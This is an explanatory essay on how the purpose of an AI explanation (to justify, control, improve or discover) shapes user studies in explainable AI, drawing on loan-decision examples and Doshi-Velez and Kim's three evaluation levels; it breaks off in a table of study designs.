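# Explaining to discover, justify, control or improve: how the purpose of an AI explanation shapes user studies

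## What is a user study of explanations?

Explainable AI covers methods and research meant to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Some researchers in the field devise explanations, and others test them. A user study is an experiment that measures what people do, learn or think when they receive explanations of an AI system.

Such tests matter because the people who build explanations may be poor judges of them. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, objected that most work in the field relies on researchers' intuitions about what makes a good explanation, and that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay person. Few researchers have run such tests. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI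 in a large research database and could confirm a test with people in only 128 (0.7%). The true share is probably higher, because their search detected human testing only when a title or abstract used one of a set of phrases. An earlier survey of 300 conference papers, which they cite, put the share at about one in five.

### Predictive models and their reasons

A predictive model is a program that estimates something unknown from a set of inputs, which researchers call features. A lender's model might use an applicant's income, the size of the loan and the length of the applicant's credit history to estimate the probability that the applicant will default, meaning fail to repay. In machine learning, a learning procedure fits the model's formula to records of past loans instead of a person writing it by hand. The procedure adjusts the numbers in the formula until the model's estimates match,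 as closely as possible, whether those borrowers defaulted.

Some models are easy to read. A clerk could follow a small decision tree, which is a branching series of simple questions that fits on a page. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 user studies, classes such models as white boxes. A model is a black box if outsiders can't access its internal numbers or if it is too complex for a person to follow. Both obstacles can arise in lending. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) points out that a modern model can contain millions of interconnected variables, and that the company running it wants to protect trade secrets and keep applicants from gaming the system.

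In a loan decision, the model gives a probability, and the lender chooses a rule that turns it into a yes or a no. An explanation can concern either the probability or the decision, and an explanation of one may not explain the other.

### Two explanations of one rejected loan

Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, used real loan records from Lending Club, a peer lending platform. They fitted a model to twelve features of past loans and simulated a lender that rejects anyone whose estimated probability of default is above 23%. One rejected applicant had asked for $28,000, about $16,100 more than the average loan. The applicant's income was about $9,100 below average, and their credit history was 92 months shorter than average. The model was simple enough for a statistician to read, but the two kinds of explanation that follow need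 only its inputs and outputs, so they would also work on a model whose inner workings are hidden.

A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. A widely used method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), starts from an imaginary applicant with a default value, such as the average, for every feature. It swaps in the real applicant's values one at a time and records how much the output changes each time. Because features interact, the order of the swaps affects the result, so SHAP averages each feature's effect over all possible orders, or over a sample when there are many features. For the rejected applicant, the loan amount received the largest score.

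A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's output. In an example from Wachter and colleagues, an applicant who earns £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. There were six counterfactuals for the Lending Club applicant. One was that the lender would have approved a loan of average size, about $11,900. Another was that the lender would have approved the full $28,000 if the applicant had had an average income and an average credit history. Raising income to the average would not have been enough by itself.

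The attribution scores don't show that. A second rejected applicant in the same data had the same most important features, but an average income alone would have reversed the decision for this person. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also constructed a small case in which a feature with no influence on the decision gets the largest attribution score. A system acts whenever its score reaches 1, and the score is A + B + 10AC + 10BC, where each letter is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent. With all three present, the score is 22, and the averaged contributions are 6 for A, 6 for B and 10 for C. But C never affects the decision, because the score is at least 1 if A or B is present and 0 if both are absent, whatever C is. Computing the attribution on the decision instead of the score gives C a value of zero, but the values for A and B still don't show whether one or both would have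 to change to reverse the decision.

Counterfactuals also have weaknesses. They can change depending on whom the applicant is compared with. When the researchers compared the first applicant with similar people whom the system would approve, instead of with the average, the loan amount was no longer a counterfactual, and the only one left was an income about $32,600 higher. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) also notes that the advice holds only if the model hasn't changed when the applicant reapplies.

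### How a user study works

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested explanations of this sort on 288 people recruited online. Participants acted as loan officers. After eight practice cases with feedback, they approved or rejected eight more applications without feedback and earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The AI was right on five of those eight, although participants had read that its accuracy was 83%. The researchers included extra errors to see whether people would follow bad advice.

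There were six groups. One saw only the application, and another also saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and its stated accuracy. The other four saw all of that plus one type of explanation each: feature attributions, counterfactuals, similar past cases or an if-then rule. The second group is the important comparison. A no-explanation group does the same task without explanations, and if it also sees the AI's prediction, as this one did, any advantage the other groups have over it comes from the explanation rather than the prediction. Rong and colleagues warn against leaving such a group out, because a study that compares explanations only with each other will always find a best one but can't show whether it was better than no explanation.

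Comparisons of this kind depend on who ends up in which group. If people are assigned at random, the groups should differ, on average, only in what the researchers show them. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) randomly assigned 316 people to groups in a study about raising a credit card limit. Alternatively, each person can work under every condition in turn. This takes fewer people, which helps when experts are scarce, but what participants see first can affect what they do later. Of the studies Rong and colleagues reviewed, slightly more than 55% used separate groups and around 30% had each person work under every condition.

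Experts are scarce. One medical study in that survey had fourteen professionals, and another had five. By contrast, nearly half of the studies reviewed in *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) recruited non-experts through crowdsourcing platforms, where people do small online jobs for pay. In Cau and Spano's study, the participants who played loan officers rated their experience of approving loans at an average of 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 5.

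An objective measure records what participants do or know, such as whether they decide correctly, can predict the model's output on a new case, or can name a change that would reverse it. Xuan and colleagues asked ten questions, and for six of them the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". Participants who had seen only a feature attribution with a brief note got 49.3% of the ten right. Those who had also practised with a chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits and supplied a second explanation where needed got 76.0%. An effect size measures how large such a difference is, here 26.7 percentage points, rather than how confidently researchers can rule out chance. Every group in the study saw an explanation, so the difference is evidence that the chatbot helped, not that explanations in general do.

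A subjective measure records what participants report, such as their trust, satisfaction or sense of understanding. In the questionnaire from *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), for instance, participants rate their agreement with "I understand the process by which the decision was made". These answers are easy to collect but can mislead. Across the studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed, explanations tended to raise people's sense that they understood a model, but tests of their actual understanding had mixed results.

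The two kinds of measure can also rank explanations differently. Cau and Spano's participants rated counterfactuals as harder to understand than feature attributions, but a follow-up analysis linked counterfactuals to more accurate decisions. That link is worth testing further, but it is tentative, because the preplanned test of whether attributions led to more accurate decisions than the other conditions found no significant effect.

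### One explanation, several questions

The rejected applicant wants to know what to do differently, or whether they have grounds to contest the refusal. A loan officer reviewing the same case has to decide whether the recommendation is sound. Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) suggest in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* that seeing similar past applicants would help the officer more than a list of changes the applicant could make. The developer wants to find out where the model goes wrong, and an economist might want to learn why borrowers default.

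Suppose all four receive the same counterfactual, that the lender would have approved a loan of average size. The applicant can act on it. The officer learns what would change the decision but not whether the decision is right, and the developer has one case that may or may not point to a fault. The economist learns almost nothing about borrowers, because a counterfactual describes what drives the system, not what causes borrowers to default. For example, Fernández-Loría and colleagues made the lender in their simulation stricter by 2.5 percentage points. The second applicant then needed both a smaller loan and a higher income, where either had been enough before, even though no borrower had become less likely to repay.

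People do not reliably notice when an explanation fails to fit their question. In interviews with nine lay people, Xuan and colleagues showed explanations of a decision about one applicant and asked several questions about each explanation. Four of the nine inferred from a feature attribution which way a feature should change, and seven inferred that the features in a counterfactual were the most important ones, although neither inference is sound.

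The same result can therefore count as success or failure, depending on what the explanation is for. If an explanation makes people agree with the model more often, a bank that wants its decisions accepted may be satisfied, but a developer who needs testers to catch the model's errors has reason to worry. Adadi and Berrada (2018) classified explanations by purpose: to justify, control, improve or discover. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, classified tests of explanations as application-grounded, human-grounded or functionally-grounded, according to whether they use real people and real tasks.

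## What reasons for explaining do Adadi and Berrada distinguish?

Adadi and Berrada (2018), in *Peeking Inside the Black-Box*, reviewed 381 papers on explainable AI published from 2004 to 2018. They searched research databases for terms such as "interpretable" and "black box", then followed the citations in the papers they found. They give "at least" four reasons for needing explanations of an AI system, which they say overlap: to justify, to control, to improve and to discover. The list condenses motives that researchers had already published, so it records what people hoped explanations would do and is not evidence that explanations do it.

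### Reasons for an outcome

Explaining to justify means giving reasons for a particular outcome so that people can defend, accept or challenge it. Adadi and Berrada distinguish this from describing a system's inner workings or general logic. A bank could publish every number in its lending formula without giving a rejected applicant a reason for the refusal. Mohammadkhani, Bommi and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering*. They say justification requires showing how the inputs are connected to the output, but not describing the model's components. They suggest questions that such an explanation should answer: which features determined the result, why two different cases got the same result, and how large a change would have led to a different one. Counterfactual explanations answer the last question directly.

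Adadi and Berrada think justification matters most when a decision is unexpected. They also expect it to help organisations show auditors that their decisions are fair, and so to build trust. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation added a further motive. It took effect in May 2018, four months before the survey came out, and many researchers believed that it contained a "right to explanation". In their review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Vilone and Longo (2020) read Article 22 of the regulation as letting people obtain an explanation of an automated decision and contest it. Legal scholars have disputed whether the regulation grants a right to an explanation.

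A bank may justify a decision only to get people to accept it. Zerilli (2022) describes the more demanding aim of enabling interested parties to assess whether an automated decision is justified. A researcher testing justification therefore has to decide whether success means that people accept the decision or that they judge it soundly. Zerilli also observes that most research in the field has focused on justification, and that control and improvement have tended to come second.

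### Finding faults and making models better

Explaining to control means explaining a system so that people can find and correct its flaws. Adadi and Berrada argue that people who understand how a system behaves are more likely to notice previously unknown weaknesses and can correct mistakes quickly while little is at stake, which programmers call debugging.

Explaining to improve means giving explanations so that people can make the model better. Adadi and Berrada argue that users who know why a system produced an output will also know how to make it smarter, and they imagine people and machines repeating this process many times. But knowing why may not be enough. A developer might learn that a lending model relies heavily on the applicant's postcode and still not know whether removing the postcode would make the model more or less accurate.

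Explaining to control and explaining to improve are hard to separate, because correcting an error usually makes a model better. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, a research centre at the University of York, gives the same four reasons in its guidance but replaces "control" with "correct". Its entry on correcting errors already mentions improving the algorithm's performance, so the separate entry on improvement adds little.

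One workable way to distinguish control from improvement is by whether the model changes. Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, describe control as users identifying and correcting mistakes. On that reading, a loan officer who overrides a bad recommendation has controlled the system without improving it, since the model will make the same mistake with the next similar applicant. A developer who retrains the model changes its output for later applicants.

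### Learning something new

For Adadi and Berrada, explaining to discover means giving explanations so that people learn new facts. Their main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. They would like it to explain the strategy it had learned. They also say it would be no surprise if people one day learned hidden laws of biology, chemistry and physics from explainable models. Both examples were hopes in 2018. Adadi and Berrada treat the program's strength as a sign that there was something to learn from it, but they don't show that anyone had learned it from an explanation.

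The survey also reports that Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, doubted the usefulness of explanations in general. He noted that people are poor at explaining their own decisions, and claimed that observing a system's outputs over time would be enough to judge its credibility. Observing outputs is a serious alternative to explanation if the aim is trust, but it helps less with discovery. A player who watches AlphaGo Zero win many games learns that its moves work, but has to find out alone why they work and when else to use them.

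Adadi and Berrada's guidance on when explanations are worth providing also fits some purposes better than others. They say the need depends on how opaque the system is and how much its mistakes matter, so a program for targeting advertisements needs less explaining than one for diagnosing disease. This is sensible advice for justification and control, but it doesn't account for their example of a Go program, whose reasons people would want to know even though its mistakes harm nobody.

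### An earlier list

Much of this had appeared a year earlier in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017), which gave four arguments for explanations: verifying the system, improving it, learning from it and complying with legislation. Both lists also illustrate learning with a Go program from DeepMind, and both then mention hidden laws in the same three sciences.

Learning from the system corresponds closely to explaining to discover. Samek and colleagues reason that a system trained on millions of examples may pick up patterns that people miss because they learn from far fewer. Both lists include improvement, but it covers more in the 2017 list. There it includes detecting biases in a model or its data, which Adadi and Berrada's wording would place under control. It also includes choosing between models, because two equally accurate models can base their decisions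 on different features.

Explaining to justify covers more than complying with legislation. As examples of compliance, Samek and colleagues mention a person whose bank has refused them a loan and the problem of assigning responsibility when a system makes a wrong decision. But a doctor who explains a recommendation to a worried patient is also justifying it, even if no law requires her to.

The loosest match is between verification and control. Samek and colleagues illustrate verification with a model that estimated the risk of dying from pneumonia and had learned that patients with asthma and heart problems were much less likely to die than otherwise healthy people. Any doctor would see that these conditions don't protect patients, since both make recovery harder. Those patients had survived more often because hospitals watched them more closely. If a hospital had used the model to decide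 who needed care, it could have sent home the people in most danger.

Verification in this sense is a check on whether to trust the model, and it can end without any correction. A doctor may simply approve the model or refuse to use it. The aim of control is to keep a system working properly. Markus and colleagues objected that Adadi and Berrada's list leaves out a common motive, checking whether a model has other desirable properties, such as fairness, privacy or reliable performance on new data. They also cautioned that explanations can't guarantee any of these properties.

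### What is the discovery about?

*Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2018) also uses the pneumonia model, but as an example of a different purpose, knowledge discovery. It says that the link between asthma and survival "turns out to be true", because patients with asthma received more aggressive treatment. Samek and colleagues had said that the same pattern could not be true. Both are right, because they mean different things. Patients with asthma in those hospitals did die less often, but asthma did not protect them.

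An explanation of this model could lead to at least three pieces of knowledge:

- The model lowers its estimate of risk when a patient has asthma. This is a fact about the model.
- In the hospital records, patients with asthma died less often than others. This is a fact about the data.
- Intensive treatment helps patients with asthma to survive pneumonia. This is a claim about the world.

A faithful explanation gives the first directly. The second also requires the model to have captured the records accurately. The third requires medical knowledge and information about how the hospitals treated their patients, and a careful researcher would want further evidence before relying on it.

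People have used Adadi and Berrada's "discover" category in different ways. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy takes it to mean finding out which parameters or characteristics strongly influence what an algorithm learns, so the discoveries are about the model and its training. Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, apply it to novices looking for unknown relationships in an unfamiliar dataset. Their participants play zookeepers who must work out which plants keep a pack of imaginary aliens healthy. Players who succeed learn a rule about the game's data, not about real animals.

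In *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries* (2019), Roscher, Bohn and colleagues repeat Adadi and Berrada's four reasons and argue that the user's goal determines what counts as an explanation. A regulator checking formal requirements may be content with examples or a feature attribution for a single case, while a scientist usually wants to understand the process that produced the data. Roscher and colleagues therefore separate algorithmic explanations, which reveal why a model reached its decision, from scientific ones. They hold that an algorithm usually can't supply a scientific explanation alone, because someone has to interpret its output with knowledge of the field. In *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems*, the philosopher Florian Boge makes a compatible distinction between the proximate aim of explaining, which may always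 be to explain some aspect of machine learning, and the ultimate aims that people pursue by doing so.

An explanation of one model may reveal a quirk of that model rather than a pattern in the data. In *Explain to Question not to Justify*, Biecek and Samek (2024) recommend comparing many models that perform almost equally well but behave differently, a group known as a Rashomon set. If all the models rely on the same relationship, the data probably have one clear description. If they disagree, an explanation of only one could mislead someone about the data.

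Samek is also an author of the 2017 list, and his later paper with Biecek places discovery closer to control and improvement. It groups learning from models with exploring and debugging them, as work for experts, separate from explanations that help lay people accept or challenge decisions. The grouping makes sense if discovery starts with facts about the model, because a developer looking for faults and a scientist looking for patterns can begin with the same explanation. If they find something odd, the developer may want to remove it, while the scientist wants to know whether it is real.

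### Who is it new to?

Knowledge can be new to one learner or new to everyone. Roscher and colleagues reserve "discoveries" for things not known before and use "insights" for a deeper understanding. Markus and colleagues include both kinds of newness when they say that discovery can serve education as well as research. For example, a medical student might use a model to learn something specialists already know, while a drug developer hopes to learn something new to everyone. Players in the Alien Zoo are like the student, because the researchers who built the game already know its rule.

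Researchers running an experiment can mark participants' answers as right or wrong if they already know the correct answer, but if nobody knows it, they must find another way to check a supposed discovery. Success on problems with known answers is weaker evidence about problems with unknown answers, where people may not know which patterns are worth looking for.

The best-known case of a system finding something new to everyone comes from Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, beat the champion Lee Sedol in a game in which the 37th move was decisive. The Go expert Fan Hui said, "I've never seen a human play this move." Samek and colleagues present the episode as knowledge passing from a machine to people, and they expect professional players to have adopted AlphaGo's strategies. But AlphaGo gave no explanation of the move, and during the match nobody knew why it had played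 it. Anything the professionals learned came from studying the moves themselves. The case supports the idea that a system can find something people have missed, but it can't show that explanations help people learn it. Testing that would require comparing players who received explanations with players who saw only the moves.

In 2024 Biecek and Samek cited work in which researchers did use explanations. One team found a structural class of antibiotics using an explainable model, and another examined what AlphaZero, a related program, had learned about chess. These are better examples of explaining to discover than move 37, but both report what teams of specialists achieved with explanations, without comparing them to a group that had none.

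### Purposes and tests

Adadi and Berrada present the purposes as background, to explain why the field exists. They describe Doshi-Velez and Kim's three evaluation levels later, in a part on measurement, among other ways to judge and compare explanations. They do not link any purpose to a level, so a researcher cannot learn from the survey whether, for instance, a test with lay people on a simplified task is good enough for explanations that scientists will use to look for new knowledge.

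Later researchers have had to combine the two classifications themselves. Kuhl and colleagues did so in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* and in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (2022), a second study with the same game. They label both studies as human-grounded evaluations of explaining to discover.

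## How do Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of explanations?

By 2017 many researchers described their models as interpretable, meaning that people could understand them, but they had no agreed way to check. Doshi-Velez and Kim noticed that some researchers showed that a system was useful in an application and inferred that people must understand it. Others declared that a type of model, such as a list of rules, was interpretable and then built a better model of that type. Both groups relied on "you'll know it when you see it", which gives no way to compare two methods or to predict whether a method that suits one task will suit another. In the talk *Why Interpretability*, Doshi-Velez compared the demand for interpretability to a demand for "good predictions", which is reasonable but too vague until someone turns it into concrete needs.

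### Incomplete problems

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete, because nobody has written down everything the system should achieve or avoid. Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. A lender can't know whether an applicant will default, but it can estimate the probability and set a rule for acting on it. If the lender also wants its decisions to be fair but can't say exactly what fairness requires, more records of past loans won't tell it. Even without a definition of fairness, an explanation may show people that the model relies on, say, postcodes, and they can then judge whether that is acceptable.

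The 2017 paper gives five cases of incompleteness:

- Scientific understanding: people want knowledge but have no complete way of stating what knowledge is, so the best they can do is ask for explanations that they can turn into knowledge.
- Safety: nobody can list every situation in which a complex system, such as a self-driving car, might fail.
- Ethics: a notion of fairness may be too abstract to program, and a system may have biases that nobody thought to look for.
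- Mismatched objectives: the system pursues a stand-in for the real goal. A medical system might choose the best drug for controlling cholesterol without considering whether the patient will keep taking it.
- Trade-offs: two goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, are each well defined, but nobody knows exactly how much of one they must give up for the other.

These cases describe what is missing from a problem, whereas Adadi and Berrada's purposes describe what people want to do with an explanation, so the two lists only partly match. Scientific understanding is closest to discovery, and safety is close to control. Ethics can involve control, if the aim is to find a bias, or justification, if a lender has to defend a refusal. Mismatched objectives cover several purposes. In one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples, an engineer studies a model of engine failures to build a better car,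 which is closer to discovery than to correcting the model. Trade-offs have no obvious counterpart, and none of the five cases is mainly about improving a model.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also say that explanations are unnecessary when bad results have no significant consequences, or when people have studied the problem and tested the system in use so thoroughly that they trust it. Their examples include sorting letters by postal code and avoiding collisions between aircraft. In exempting low-stakes systems, they overlook discovery as a purpose of explanation, as Adadi and Berrada do in their similar advice.

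### Three levels of test

The three evaluation levels differ in who takes part and what they do. The loan examples here are illustrations.

| Level | Participants | Task | Example with the loan model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | People who do the task, usually experts | The real task or a close version of it | Loan officers decide on applications with the model's help |
| Human-grounded | People, often lay people | A simplified task | People recruited online predict the model's decisions |
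| Functionally-grounded | None | A formal measure | A program counts the features in each explanation |

An application-grounded test measures the result the explanation is meant to produce, such as finding more errors, discovering new facts or discriminating less. Success is therefore strong evidence that the explanation works for that application. However, these tests are expensive, and results from different applications are hard to compare. To save time and attract more volunteers, researchers can give experts part of the task or a simpler version. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) found in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* that researchers who study explanations of language-processing models rarely run application-grounded tests.

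Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing a system's explanations with explanations written by people. For example, an experienced loan officer could write reasons for approving or rejecting each application, and other officers could then decide using her reasons, the system's or none. Comparing the system's explanations with none shows whether they help at all, and the officer's explanations show how much help a good colleague could have given. Suppose officers decide correctly 70% of the time without explanations, 74% with the system's and 85% with the colleague's. The system's explanations would help, but less than a third as much as the colleague's. This comparison is harder to arrange when the purpose is discovery, because nobody can write the human explanation if a system has found something that no person knows, as AlphaGo may have done with its 37th move.

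Human-grounded tests are cheaper and can include more people. They suit general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have little time, because the researcher can simplify the task and hold everything else constant. In Cau and Spano's human-grounded study, people recruited online played loan officers. The study can show that people are able to use an explanation, but not that professional loan officers would make better decisions with it.

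A functionally-grounded test uses a formal measure in place of people's performance. One common measure is sparsity, which favors explanations that use few features. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such tests most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that the measure tracks something useful. They also accept these tests when a method is at an early stage or when experimenting on people would be unethical. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a tutorial based on the paper, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017) asked whether an explanation with five units would save more patients than one with ten, a question that can't be answered by counting units.

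### Three simplified tasks

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tasks for human-grounded tests. A researcher could try all of them on the rejected applicant who asked for $28,000.

In a binary forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. They might compare a feature attribution, in which the loan amount has the largest score, with a counterfactual explanation that the lender would have approved a loan of about $11,900. The test is quick, but it records only which explanation people prefer, and they may prefer whatever matches their expectations. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, give the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led to a prediction. Many saliency methods produced similar maps for a trained model and for one with random settings. Researchers were slow to notice,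 partly because the maps showed what they expected to see.

In forward simulation, participants see an explanation and an input, and predict the model's output. The right answer is whatever the model would do, even if the model is wrong about the borrower. The researcher might ask what the lender would decide if the applicant still wanted $28,000 but had an average income. The lender would still refuse, but participants can't work this out if they have seen only the attribution or only the counterfactual about the loan amount. Those who saw the counterfactual could answer at once if the question were about a loan of $11,900. The choice of questions can therefore determine which explanation scores better.

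In counterfactual simulation, participants see an explanation, an input and the output, and say what would have to change to produce a different output. For this applicant, asking for an average loan would change the output, but raising income to the average would not. Participants who have just read a counterfactual explanation may only need to repeat it, which gives that type of explanation an unfair advantage. A question about a different applicant is harder. An average income alone would have changed the output for the second rejected applicant, so a participant who assumes both cases work the same way will get one wrong.

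Forward and counterfactual simulation both test what people know about the model, not what they know about borrowers.

### How the levels should inform each other

Doshi-Velez and Kim want results at each level to guide work at the others. Suppose researchers observe that loan officers spend two minutes on each case. They could then give lay people two minutes to use explanations of different lengths. If short explanations work best, the number of features becomes a reasonable formal measure, and programmers can design methods that keep it low. Finally, the researchers should return to the loan officers to check that the new explanations help them. Researchers would need evidence that the simplified tests predict real use, because lay people may not use explanations as officers do, and an explanation with few features may leave out the one that matters.

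To find out which methods suit which tasks, Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a large table, or matrix. Each row is a real task, each column is a method of explanation, and each entry records how well people did the task with that method. One entry might record how well a small decision tree helped doctors to identify pneumonia in patients under 30. Researchers could then use matrix factorization, a technique familiar from film recommendations, to look for a few hidden factors behind the results. It gives every task *i* and every method *j* a short list of numbers and chooses them so that, with two factors,

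performance(*i*, *j*) ≈ *u*ᵢ₁*v*ⱼ₁ + *u*ᵢ₂*v*ⱼ₂

The *u* values describe what the task requires, and the *v* values describe what the method provides. Suppose the first factor turns out to be speed and the second an overview of the whole model. With invented numbers, a bedside decision might require (0.9, 0.1), and a short explanation of one case might provide (0.8, 0.1). The predicted score for this pair is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. A long summary of the model that provides (0.2, 0.9) would score 0.27 for the same decision. For a scientist exploring data, whose task requires (0.2, 0.8), the summary would score 0.76 and the short explanation 0.24. Once researchers know the numbers for a new task, they can predict which methods are worth trying.

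The factorization produces factors without labels, so researchers would have to guess what they represent and test their guesses. Filling the matrix would also be expensive, since every entry requires an application-grounded experiment, and ten tasks with ten methods would need a hundred. The entries need a common scale, and it isn't obvious how to score a scientist's discovery against a doctor's diagnosis. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) proposes giving the factors a more central role by working out what a task requires as a separate step and then designing the explanation method to fit.

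### What might make tasks and methods alike

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest some likely factors, which researchers could test more cheaply with simplified tasks. Four concern the task:

- Scope: a global explanation describes the patterns in a model as a whole, and a local one gives the reasons for a single decision.
- The location and severity of the incompleteness: someone may be generally curious about self-driving cars, want to know whether they drive safely in cities, or want to check a fixed list of situations in which a car might leave the road.
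- Time: a nurse may have seconds to read an explanation, while a scientist may have days.
- Expertise: specialists may prefer a larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

The method-related factors involve cognitive chunks, the basic units of an explanation. The letters CIAFBINSA are hard to remember as nine units but easy as three: CIA, FBI and NSA. A chunk might be a single feature, a group of features with a familiar name, or a typical example. Explanations also differ in how many chunks they contain and how they organise them, for instance by defining a new term and using it in later rules. Doshi-Velez and Kim also ask how the chunks combine and how well people understand statements of uncertainty.

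Doshi-Velez and Kim expect global explanations to suit science and local ones to suit justifying a particular decision. They also expect scientists to accept spending a long time inspecting an explanation. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), Subhash, Chen and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, add that people with different purposes can tolerate different errors. A loan applicant needs a short list of changes, each of which would alter the decision. A scientist studying how proteins interact can use her knowledge to discard false leads, but she may miss a discovery if the explanation omits a real pattern. An explanation designed for the applicant could therefore be too short for the scientist.

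These expectations are plausible but remain hypotheses. Scientific interest can also be local. For example, the Go players who wanted to understand AlphaGo's 37th move needed an explanation of one decision, although they presumably hoped to learn something that would apply to other games.

Doshi-Velez and Kim later joined a team that tested some of the factors. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people online and analysed the results of 367. They excluded the others, mostly for failing the practice questions. Participants used sets of if-then rules to answer questions about meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so they couldn't rely on prior knowledge. The team kept forward simulation, but replaced the forced choice with checking whether a given recommendation followed from the rules. It also asked participants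 whether a specified change would make a recommendation right or wrong.

Each new concept in the rules added about six seconds to the time people took to answer correctly, and each extra line added about one second. Repeating terms made no significant difference. Concepts may have added more time than lines partly because participants had to work through every concept to reach the answer but could skim past lines that didn't apply. Doshi-Velez and Kim had suggested that defining new units could limit how much a person has to process at once. Surprisingly, participants were roughly 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules named a concept and defined it separately than when they spelled it out in place. Every question was about a different alien, so participants had little chance to get used to a new term. A scientist who works with the same explanation for days might find the term worth learning.

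None of these variations had a significant effect on accuracy, but people were significantly less accurate on the counterfactual questions than on forward simulation. Lage and colleagues thought people probably worked out the model's answer first and then reasoned about the change. They left it to later research to connect these basic skills to real tasks such as finding errors.

### Matching the claim to the test

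Doshi-Velez and Kim's main rule is that the type of evaluation should match the claim. Someone who claims that an explanation helps in a particular application should test it there, or at least in an experiment with people on a closely related task. Someone who claims only to have produced sparser explanations can use a functionally-grounded test. But researchers who show that their explanations of a loan model mention fewer features can't conclude from this that loan officers will make better decisions.

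They also ask researchers to report what is incomplete about their problem, the level of evaluation, and the relevant factors of the task and the method. Readers could then more easily tell a study of people who had thirty seconds to read a local explanation from a study of scientists who spent a week with a global one.

### Later changes to the scheme

Doshi-Velez and Kim first called their paper *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, and they were already revising its terms in the tutorial that year. They replaced "incompleteness" with "underspecification", merged mismatched objectives with trade-offs, and expanded the ethics case to include the legal duty to explain. They also made debugging a separate case, which brings the list closer to control and improvement. They renamed human-grounded tests "cognition-based" and arranged the levels along a spectrum, from functionally-grounded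 tests, which are low in cost and validity, to application-grounded tests, which are high in both. They moved the audience's training from the task factors to the method factors, which suggests that the boundary between the two groups is loose.

In their 2021 article, Kim and Doshi-Velez treated explanation as one of several ways to check that a system behaves as promised. If people can quantify a goal, they can measure whether the system meets it without understanding the system. This follows from the original argument, since a measurable goal is no longer incomplete in that respect. But people have to decide beforehand what to measure, while inspecting a model can reveal flaws nobody was looking for.

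The meaning of "functionally-grounded" has also shifted. Madsen and colleagues use it for tests of whether an explanation accurately reflects the model, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim meant any formal stand-in for the quality of an explanation, such as sparsity. A very sparse explanation can still misrepresent the model. Subhash and colleagues avoid the confusion by separating four groups of measurable properties: how stable an explanation is when the input changes slightly, how faithful it is to the model, how much effort it takes to read, and whether it is equally good for different groups of people. They suggest checking these before paying for a user study.

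*Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes interpretability tests in which large language models, the programs behind chatbots, take the place of people. It leaves open how well the results predict human understanding. By the 2017 definitions, these tests are functionally-grounded because they involve no people, even if the questions resemble those in a human-grounded test.

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, consider explanations given through conversation. Functionally-grounded tests don't fit these well, because the person's replies shape the explanation. A language model could play the person's part during development, but Kim and colleagues still want to know whether real people benefit. They also value human understanding for its own sake, whereas the 2017 tutorial described interpretability as knowing enough for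 the task at hand.

This change brings the scheme closer to discovery. Kim and colleagues separate learning something from a model from getting it to do what people want. If a chess program has a concept that people lack, a researcher can ask players whether the concept applies to new positions and compare their answers with the program's, which is a form of forward simulation. If the researcher cannot obtain the program's answers, Kim and colleagues would instead measure the end result by checking whether the players' chess ratings improve.

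## How does the purpose of an explanation shape an experiment?

The purpose of an explanation determines what an experiment has to measure, and the evaluation level determines who takes part and how realistic the task is. The table gives one possible application-grounded design for each purpose, using the loan model.

| Purpose | Participants | Task | Comparison group sees | Measure | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
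| Justify | Loan applicants | Accept or contest decisions, some of which break the lender's own policy | The decisions alone | Sound decisions accepted and unsound ones contested | People judge the decisions more accurately |
| Control | Loan officers | Decide on applications with the model's advice, which is sometimes wrong | The applications and the advice | Wrong advice overridden and right advice followed | Officers catch more errors without rejecting more good advice |
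| Improve | Developers | Change the model or its data, then retrain it | The model, its data and its test results | The new model's accuracy or fairness on unseen applications | The new models beat those of the comparison group |
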